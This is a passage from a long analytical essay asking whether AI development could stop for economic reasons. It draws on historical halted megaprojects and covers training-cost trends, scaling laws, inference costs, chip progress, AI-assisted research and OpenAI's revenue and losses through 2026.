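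These are only a few cases, and people remember most of them because they ended so conspicuously. Nobody has counted how often governments and companies have attempted projects that were expensive, indivisible and useless until complete, or how many they finished. If, hypothetically, they finished 90 out of 100, a historian who studied only the ten failures would find all three features every time and might wrongly conclude that they doom a project.

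The four questions narrow the sample further because they favour halts with a recorded refusal. Many steps must have ended when an engineer guessed the price and never asked for the money. Heninger's graphs are a broader sample that does not depend on fame, but he was looking for a different pattern and did not sort the pauses by cause.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people gave up a technology with a large expected gain because they were concerned about harm to others. These are not economic halts, because the payer expected to profit, but the two kinds can overlap. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner partly because environmental campaigners opposed it on behalf of the people who would have lived under its sonic booms.

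The LHC provides a rough check because it was an expensive step that was funded. Like the Super Collider, it was useless until complete. It also relied on magnets that were harder to make than the Super Collider's and ran well over its budget, so these features alone could not have led to the Super Collider's cancellation.

The other step is TSMC's 5 nm factory in Taiwan, which TSMC was building in the same year that GlobalFoundries gave up. The factory cost about $17 billion, more than the highest estimate of what GlobalFoundries would have needed to keep competing, but TSMC had enough customers to keep it busy.

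## How the cost of larger AI models became a question, 2018 to 2026

Like TSMC and unlike GlobalFoundries, AI companies have so far kept paying for the next step, although each generation of larger models has cost several times as much as the one before. People have predicted since 2018 that this would have to stop. Most of these predictions extrapolate the trend in cost until it reaches an absurd sum, and the predicted date depends heavily on what counts as the cost of a model.

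### A tenfold increase every year

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) was the first widely read measurement of its growth. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. It increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

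This came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but the limit looked far off. The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

*On AI and Compute*, a blog post about the measurement, at first took it as a sign that powerful AI was closer than people thought. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) pointed out that such a fast trend also had to end soon. Chips were getting cheaper far too slowly to offset the growth in compute, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research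 budget of Amazon or Google, and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. Companies would then reach their limit in about four years and the government in five or six. Even chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only three or four years.

He was right that the pace could not last, but it slowed long before anyone ran out of money. By his estimate, costs should have reached $20 billion between early 2022 and early 2023. OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said training it cost "more than" $100 million. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts GPT-4's compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 120 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, whereas tenfold growth each year would have made it more than 200,000 times.

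Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of models, since AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. A larger study in 2022 found that compute had doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s. That fourfold annual growth is still very fast, but it left companies much more time before they reached Carey's limits.

### Lines drawn into the 2030s

Costs grew more slowly than compute because chips kept improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that the cost of the final training run had roughly tripled each year. If that continued, one run would cost 1 percent of American GDP in 2032.

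Lennart Heim, who studied compute governance and had worked on the 2022 study, warned in 2023 that the hardware for training a single model could in theory cost more than the GDP of the United States by around the mid-2030s. He did not expect anyone to spend that much. "At some point you will hit the limits," he told Meyer for *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024), adding that a model worth 1 percent of GDP would have to be quite good. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called his own institute's median projection of $140 billion for 2030 a naive extrapolation.

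Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected costs to rise faster than this. In August 2023 he said that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. Companies don't publish the costs needed to check this. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each spent about $10 billion on all their training in a year, as described below, so a single model at that price in 2025 looks unlikely.

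### How to estimate the cost of a model

The most careful estimates are those that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues published in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They studied 41 models, each of which was among the ten largest by compute when it appeared. Chips are still useful after a training run, so they charged each run only with the value that its chips lost while it lasted. Newer chips do more calculation per dollar, and for this reason they assumed that a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. That corresponds to a continuous loss of 32.2 percent a year:

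cost of chips ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The value per chip includes its share of the server and the network. The electricity bill is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the power each chip draws and the price per kilowatt-hour, with an allowance for cooling.

This gives the cost of the final run, which produces the finished model. Developers also use compute for experiments and failed attempts beforehand, and for tests and adjustments afterward. Cottier and colleagues estimated that this work brings total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. The cost of developing a model also includes the pay of researchers and engineers, some of it in company shares.

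Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips at $40,000 each. A year later, when each chip is worth $28,800, it uses all of them for a final training run of 100 days. Over the run's 240 million chip-hours, the chips lose $254 million in value. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.25 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, power adds $24 million. Experiments and other work bring the total compute to 2.5 times that of the final run. The company also employs 300 researchers for two years, at $500,000 each per year.

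| What the figure includes | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Chips' loss of value in the final run | 254 |
| The same, with electricity | 278 |
| The same, with experiments and other compute | 695 |
| The same, with staff | 995 |
| Renting the chips for the final run alone, at $2.50 an hour | 600 |
| Buying all the chips | 4,000 |

People could quote any of these six figures as "the cost of the model", and the largest is nearly 16 times the smallest. The model has to bring in more than $995 million to be worth developing. But the company can't begin unless it finds $4 billion for chips or gets someone else to buy them and rent them to it.

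Estimates of GPT-4's cost also vary depending on what they include. Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million for the chips and electricity used in its final training run, about $90 million for the hardware used throughout its development, and $800 million for buying the chips. Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million is consistent with the cost of the whole development, including staff. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost and energy 2 to 6 percent.

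They found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used cloud rental prices instead, the costs were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, so the growth rate is more reliable than the cost of any one model. However, it rises to about threefold a year without the models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess. The figures exclude data-centre buildings and the purchase of data.

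Counting different costs also shifts the alarming dates by several years. The table below starts from GPT-4 in March 2023 and continues the growth rates that Cottier and colleagues found. It keeps American GDP fixed at $30.5 trillion, the figure in an investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*

| What counts as the cost | GPT-4 | Growth per year | Reaches 1% of GDP | Reaches all of GDP |
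|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips' loss of value and electricity, final run | $40 million | 2.4-fold | 2033 | 2038 |
| Buying the chips | $800 million | 2.5-fold | 2029 | 2034 |

Heim's date, which was for the cost of hardware, fits the second row. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated only a short way from the first row, to a final training run costing $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### Warnings of an economic winter

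By late 2024 the question had moved from whether companies could afford larger models to whether the models would earn the money back. Martens (2024), an economist at the Brussels research institute Bruegel, warned of an "economic winter" in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*. Martens thought investors might withdraw because the returns did not justify the cost, even though the technology was still progressing. In earlier AI winters, investors had withdrawn because progress had stopped.

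He expected a single model to cost $60 billion by 2030 and, if the trend continued, nearly $6 trillion by 2035. He estimated that productivity in the advanced economies would have to grow by 3 percent a year to sustain the costs even until 2030. The forecasts he compared were far lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than about half a percent over a decade, and economists at Goldman Sachs expected nearly 10 percent, or about 1 percent a year.

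Martens's dates are probably too early. He started from a cost of more than $100 million per model. If the cost instead started at GPT-4's $40 million and grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach about $15 billion at the start of 2030. He also wrote that AI chips lose all their value in 8.5 months. He seems to have misread the rate that Cottier and colleagues used, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, as 140 percent. At the rate they meant, a chip takes a little over two years to lose half its value. But his main point doesn't depend on these numbers, because a cost that more than doubles every year will eventually overtake any plausible growth in productivity. No such winter has come in the two years since he wrote.

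In the same month, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown asked an audience at the TED AI conference whether companies were really going to train models that cost hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars. He thought this way of making progress would stop working at some point. Soon afterward, the press reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company had hoped.

Brown's alternative was to let models think for longer before answering. In his work on poker, letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. OpenAI had just released o1, which works this way, and other companies soon built similar models. These models improved quickly, but the method moves some of the cost from training to use, because the extra thinking costs money each time. There is no sign that anyone has yet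 spent hundreds of billions on a single training run, so Brown's question remains open.

In its analysis of scaling through 2030, Epoch AI judged that supplies of power and chips would probably allow a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by then. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, however, forecasts that funding can't keep up the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that otherwise it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in compute. It is too early to judge either forecast.

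### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The newest figures on training costs are mostly totals for whole companies. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) says OpenAI's leaked financial documents suggest training costs of roughly $10 billion. *Measurable* (excors, 2026), a reader's comment on the technology site LWN, cites a report that Anthropic expected to spend $12 billion on training in 2026 and $7 billion on running its models for paying customers. The Anthropic training figure is second-hand, but it is close to OpenAI's.

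These budgets presumably cover every model a company is working on and all its experiments. They suggest that Cottier and colleagues' forecast of a $1 billion final run by the start of 2027 was about right or slightly late. Such a run would take a tenth of OpenAI's training budget, or a smaller share of Anthropic's.

The compute available to the leading companies roughly triples every year, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 blog post. Raffel writes that the cost of training a model rises about fivefold a year, and attributes the figure to Epoch AI. This rate is twice the one in the 2024 study and probably describes growth in compute rather than in cost.

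Raffel, an AI researcher, wonders whether language models will level off as the speed of airliners did. He cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small display bug in an app. The model built an elaborate system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and he doubts that most users need a stronger model than they already have. His example is fair for simple repairs, but we can infer less from it about long or difficult tasks, which a weaker model might not finish.

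Companies invest far more in data centres than they spend on training, because they also use the data centres to serve customers. The five largest American technology companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs $40 billion to $50 billion including its chips, so the 2025 sum would have paid for about eight such campuses.

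The five companies spent more in 2025 than the whole Apollo programme cost, even after adjusting for inflation. As a share of the economy, the comparison is less extreme:

| Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Apollo, at its peak in 1966 | 0.3 to 0.4 percent |
| All of NASA, in the same year | 0.5 to 0.6 percent |
| Five technology companies, 2025 | 1.2 percent |
| The same companies, 2026 (forecast) | about 2.5 percent |

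The lower figure for NASA comes from Carey, who used a budget of $4.5 billion, and the higher one from a budget of a little over $5 billion. Apollo took about three-fifths of the budget. The figures for the companies are rough too. They include spending on data centres in other countries and on things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but they leave out every company except the largest five.

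By this measure, AI investment in 2025 was at least three times Apollo's peak, and in 2026 it may be six times or more. It has also passed 1 percent of GDP, the most Carey thought the government might spend, though he meant on one experiment and this money buys equipment for a whole industry. A $10 billion training budget is only about 0.03 percent of GDP. The comparison with Apollo shows how large the spending is but not when it will stop, because data centres, unlike Apollo, have more than one funder and bring in revenue.

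### Whether the models kept improving

Cost has not stopped AI development so far. Companies have kept paying for larger training runs, and the models have kept improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the improvement with a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

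The tasks have changed, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable, but the trend has clearly not flattened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months in the original data, from 2019 to 2025. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, which is faster than any of the estimates for growth in the cost of training.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

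Models do worse at work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by rewarding correct answers.

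In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time were 33 times as long in estimates from METR's chart as in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. The length of these tasks at OpenAI did grow between June and October, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, AI is getting better at the work customers pay for, but this progress is well behind progress on tests.

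METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds some evidence based on confidential company material. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

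It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the extra spending bought. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of compute could do the equivalent of nearly three times as much training each year as the year before. METR thought that most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably came from AI doing research on AI. Both kinds of progress depend partly on large budgets, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. But if companies stopped increasing their spending, the models would probably keep improving for some time, though more slowly.

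## What the next step in AI costs

The next step in AI is a model that beats today's best, and developers can build one with more compute, better methods or both. Relying on more compute alone is very expensive. Better methods and chips lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, but they also help rivals with much smaller budgets.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Its error, which researchers call loss, is high when it gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates this error to compute, model size and data. For compute the usual form is

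L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L is the error, C is the compute, and A and α are constants. L₀ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Compute reduces only the first term, the reducible error. Cutting this error by 10 percent takes 0.9^(−1/α) times as much compute.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported an exponent α of about 0.05, which means that cutting reducible error by 10 percent multiplies the compute needed by 0.9^(−20), or 8.2. If the last training run cost $1 billion, a run with 10 percent less reducible error would cost $8.2 billion on the same chips with the same methods. A second 10 percent cut would bring the cost to $68 billion.

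Newer fits are less discouraging. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an exponent of 0.155, based on work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists more recent fits with separate exponents for model size (a) and data (b). If a developer balances model size and data, the exponent for compute is ab / (a + b), which gives the last two rows of this table.

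| Fit | Exponent for compute | Compute for 10% less reducible error | Compute for half the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.05 | 8.2 times | 1 million times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.155 | 2.0 times | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.18 | 1.8 times | about 50 times |
| Merrill and colleagues, 2026 (three model families) | 0.10 to 0.11 | 2.5 to 2.8 times | about 430 to 960 times |

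Even with the more favorable exponents, the improvement looks tiny. Gundlach and colleagues' formula, with A = 1,070 and L₀ = 1.7, gives an error of 1.80 for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's compute. Doubling the compute lowers the error to 1.79.

A scaling law therefore makes AI less likely to stop for technical reasons and more likely to stop for economic ones. More compute always helps a little, so there is no fixed limit like tungsten's melting point, but each further improvement of the same size multiplies the cost again. The closest historical case is chip research, where transistor counts kept growing at a steady rate only because the industry could pay for 18 times as many researchers.

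### Why error is not usefulness

Customers don't pay for lower prediction error as such, but a small change in it can matter a great deal to them. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right. If it fails on 1 percent of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and if it fails on 0.5 percent, it has the same chance of finishing one with 138 steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to explain why METR's time horizon can double when the error rate halves.

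Under the 2022 fit, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that would take nearly three years. But METR found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Errors on tokens are only loosely linked to errors on steps, but the gap is so wide that most of the improvement must have come from something other than larger runs of the original kind of training. The obvious candidates are better methods, practice on problems with checkable answers, and longer reasoning.

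Usefulness can also jump at a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that a $100,000 query could be worth its price if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. But once a model answers a customer's questions reliably, further accuracy may be worth as little to that customer as an 8K picture is to most television viewers.

### The falling cost of a given capability

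The arithmetic above assumes that methods and chips stay fixed, but both keep improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Hao and Merrill use Epoch AI's figures, in which algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year and the number of calculations a dollar buys rises 1.37-fold. Together, these gains cut the cost of a given training result by a factor of about 4.1 each year. A run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $2.4 billion in a year and $600 million in two.

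The falling cost of a given step is the strongest reason to expect that an economic halt in AI would be short. None of the historical halts ended because the step had become cheaper, but an AI company that can't afford a step this year may be able to afford it soon if people keep finding better methods. Falling costs also give a company a reason to wait, although it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

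*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that larger budgets alone can't keep AI scaling worthwhile. Suppose a company spends the same amount on compute every year for ten years. If efficiency never improves, it gets ten years' worth of compute. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, the company gets about 89 years' worth at the original efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the company gets about 346 years' worth.

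Better methods don't remove the need for compute at the frontier, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance among the leading models to training compute. Methods matter more for matching performance that somebody else has already achieved.

The price of using a model has fallen as well, but estimates of how fast depend on what they follow:

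- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given test score between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about threefold of that to algorithms and the rest to better chips and competition.
- Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year in September 2026.
- Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated list prices per token across the whole range of models on sale, adjusted for their capability. They fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last seven months of that period.

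The cheapest model that can do a job matters most to customers who are willing to switch. Zhu's slower rate is a better guide to what AI companies charge in general, though it leaves out discounts.

Token prices can fall quickly, but a cheaper model may not match the older one on every task. In July 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, which had been its best model eleven weeks earlier. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 tests and lost on the other 14. It was much worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41 percent to GPT-5.5's 82 percent.

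### Smaller models that catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Neil Thompson, who study the economics of computing in Thompson's group at MIT, argue that "meek" models, trained on small budgets, will eventually perform nearly as well as the best ones. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a company that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and chips that improve 1.4-fold.

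The table applies their rates and the exponent of 0.155, and sets the reducible error of both models to 1 at the start.

| Year | Error with a fixed budget | Error with a growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.04 | less than 0.01 | 0.04 |

The gap peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, even though by year 10 the company is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the small developer. With an exponent close to the one from 2020, the gap peaks after about ten years instead.

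Fogelson and colleagues, from the same group, later showed that this result depends on how one measures performance. The small developer eventually catches up on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a score without a maximum, it catches up only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The time horizon seems to grow much faster, so the company's lead on it would keep widening.

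Chess programs show how both can be true. The strongest ones may keep improving for a long time, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so few people need anything stronger. Customers who want the same short task done reliably will soon be happy with a small model, while those who want to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the largest.

Catching up makes an economic halt more likely because it reduces the captured return. The smaller model takes customers from the larger one, as the Boeing 747 took most of Concorde's potential passengers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by only six or seven months in cybersecurity. A company with an expensive new model might have less than a year to earn back its cost before customers have a cheaper alternative. The theory assumes that everyone gets access to better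 methods, but the lead would last longer if the top companies kept theirs secret.

### Building in parts

Unlike a half-built collider ring, which produces no physics results, a half-finished training run produces a model that works, though less well. Under the 2022 scaling law, a model trained with half the planned compute has about 11 percent more reducible error than one trained with all of it. The actual increase is probably somewhat larger, because developers adjust their training settings to the planned length of the run.

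A data centre can also be useful before it is finished, because a company can install one hall of chips and start using it before deciding whether to build the next. If the company decides against a larger training run, it can use most of the same chips to serve customers, whereas the tunnel in Texas had no other use worth paying for. Data centres therefore lack one of the conditions behind the collider's cancellation, which was that it would give little return before completion.

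Single sites have nevertheless become enormous. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre, according to Epoch AI, was a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. It has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, more than the latest price of CERN's next collider. By November Epoch AI described SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest. But the companies paying for these sites have grown too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, a campus like New Carlisle would cost about a year of Anthropic's spending.

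The power supply is harder to divide than the chips. Running New Carlisle at full power for a year would take about 9.6 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $770 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is small beside $35 billion, so the price of electricity is unlikely to stop anyone. Getting that much electricity to one place is harder, because a power station or major grid connection takes years to plan and is of little use until it is finished. Companies can partly avoid this by installing generators on site. Supplying New Carlisle would take 26 of the 42-megawatt turbines that Boom is developing.

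Because AI spending can be split into small steps, a sudden halt is less likely, but the spending is also easy to cut. A treaty bound Britain and France to finish Concorde together, and AI companies have no such treaty. The US government cancelled the last planned Apollo flights one or two at a time. AI companies could likewise slow down in small stages, without any single decision that looked like a halt.

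### The cost of longer reasoning

A company can spread the cost of a training run over all its customers, but not the cost of longer reasoning. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that recent progress has shifted costs from training to reasoning.

Since 2024 companies have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. This teaches models to reason at length before answering. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts to compare the benefits of more reinforcement learning with those of letting a model use more compute to answer. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 percent. Getting the same gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much of that training.

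Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning at first because they started with so little of it. When it adds only 1 percent to the cost of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9 percent. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in late 2025 that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that most further progress would require longer reasoning, whose cost a company can't recover by selling more of it.

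In December 2025 he also estimated what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, read the figures off a chart by METR:

| Worker | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | any | $120 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | about $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He also warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older model.

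Ord's method probably overstates the cost. It divides the whole budget by the model's time horizon, but that budget has to be large enough for tasks much longer than the horizon, because the horizon depends partly on successes at those tasks. In METR's public data, successful runs on tasks near a model's horizon have recently cost about 3 percent of what a person would charge, and this share has not risen from one leading model to the next. The share may be a little low, because models may succeed mainly at the cheaper tasks, but the cost it implies is still far below $350 an hour.

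Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities can be expensive but doubts that they stay expensive. If a job costs $50,000 when a model first manages it, and costs fall tenfold a year, it will cost $500 two years later. To score about 27 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, models needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The price per token was higher in December, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because it rests on a few points from charts without numbers and because another training method has shown more than twice the slope on a smaller scale.

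*The Price of Progress* supports both sides. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold. On a test of graduate-level science questions, progress would have been about half as fast if spending on each run of the test had stayed the same.

Running costs therefore make AI progress somewhat more likely to stop for economic reasons, mainly because fewer customers can afford a new ability in its first year. Concorde is the closest historical case, since every flight needed a lot of fuel no matter how many tickets the airline sold. The big difference is that the cost of a given AI task keeps falling, while Concorde never became more efficient.

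### If chips stop improving

Hao and Merrill asked in May 2026 how fast a company should increase its spending on training if it wants the highest profit. They imagine a company with no rivals that chooses the size of its model (n), the number of training tokens (d) and the number of tokens it sells (t). Customers pay a price p per token that rises with the model's quality q and falls as the company sells more:

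p = ω f(q) − δt

Here ω and δ are constants. Training costs 6nd/E dollars and serving customers costs 2nt/E, where E is the number of calculations a dollar buys. The most important unknown is f, which describes how much more customers will pay for a better model. In the most favourable case Hao and Merrill allow, the price rises in proportion to quality. In the case they treat as a reasonable default, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price.

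The table shows the fastest yearly growth in training spending possible for a profit-maximising company under their model, assuming that algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

| What customers pay for quality | Chips improve 1.37-fold a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to quality | 7.59-fold | 4.66-fold |
| The same amount for each doubling | 4.11-fold | 3-fold |

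Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. Hao and Merrill conclude that this is too fast in their default case, and in both cases if hardware progress stalls. They take the possibility of a stall from the researcher Tim Dettmers, who expects chips to run into physical limits.

The first conclusion is doubtful because it compares fivefold growth in calculations with limits that the table gives in dollars. As long as chips improve 1.37-fold a year, fivefold growth in calculations requires spending to grow only 3.65-fold, which is below the default limit of 4.11. Spending below the limit may still be unprofitable, because the limits are upper bounds.

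The second conclusion still holds after this correction. If chips stopped improving, five times the compute would cost five times as much, which is more than either limit allows. But a company could increase its compute more slowly. Cottier and colleagues' study found that the cost of the largest training runs had been rising about 2.4-fold a year, which would fit within even the strictest limit. So a stall in chips would slow AI down but might not stop it.

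Different assumptions could change the answer. Competition might push companies to spend more than a monopolist would, to avoid losing customers. The model treats training data as free. If developers run short of data, better chips should reduce spending on training, because there would be nothing more to train on and each calculation would cost less. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research on algorithms or chips.

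AI's dependence on chips makes an economic halt more likely. The closest case is the processor industry after 2004, when a physical limit in the transistor forced every software company to change its plans. Chipmakers also depend on AI companies, whose demand helps pay for new generations of chips, including Intel's 14A. If AI companies cut their orders, chips might improve more slowly, and the next step in AI would stay expensive for longer.

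### AI that does AI research

AI could lower the cost of its own next step by finding better algorithms. If it doubled the pace of discovery, algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, because two years' progress would take one. With chips improving at their usual rate, the $10 billion training run would cost about $800 million after a year, compared with $2.4 billion at the present pace.

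This is plausible partly because AI labour can grow so quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year it measured. Only some of those agents will do AI research, and they are not yet full substitutes for people.

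The evidence so far is that AI helps researchers a great deal without replacing them. METR, for example, thinks AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month. That shows how useful the researchers find the agents, but it doesn't measure their research output.

In October, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. In November it tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Such tasks test general competence more than the ability to invent a training method, but a research project contains many of them.

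There are limits to how much cheaper this could make the next step. Any compute that AI researchers use for experiments isn't available for training or for customers. The research can also become expensive. If the monthly doubling at OpenAI lasted a year, usage would rise about 4,000-fold, so the growth must slow down soon. New methods may also become harder to find, in which case faster research would only offset the difficulty.

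If it works, using AI to do AI research would reduce the chance of an economic halt more than anything else discussed here, because it would lower the cost of the next step just as funders were deciding whether to pay for it. The only similar historical case is chipmaking. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but the number of researchers needed to double the transistors on a chip still rose.

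## Who pays for the next step in AI, and what they get back

No matter how cheap the next step becomes, someone still has to expect to get back the money spent on it. Unlike Apollo and the Super Collider, AI companies earn a lot from the models they have already built. But their revenue does not yet cover their spending, so they also depend on investors and lenders.

### Revenue and losses

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026). It spent $34 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), which is about $21 billion more than its revenue. Zitron puts the total loss for the year at about $38.5 billion, so the other $17 billion or so presumably came from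 items outside the running of the business.

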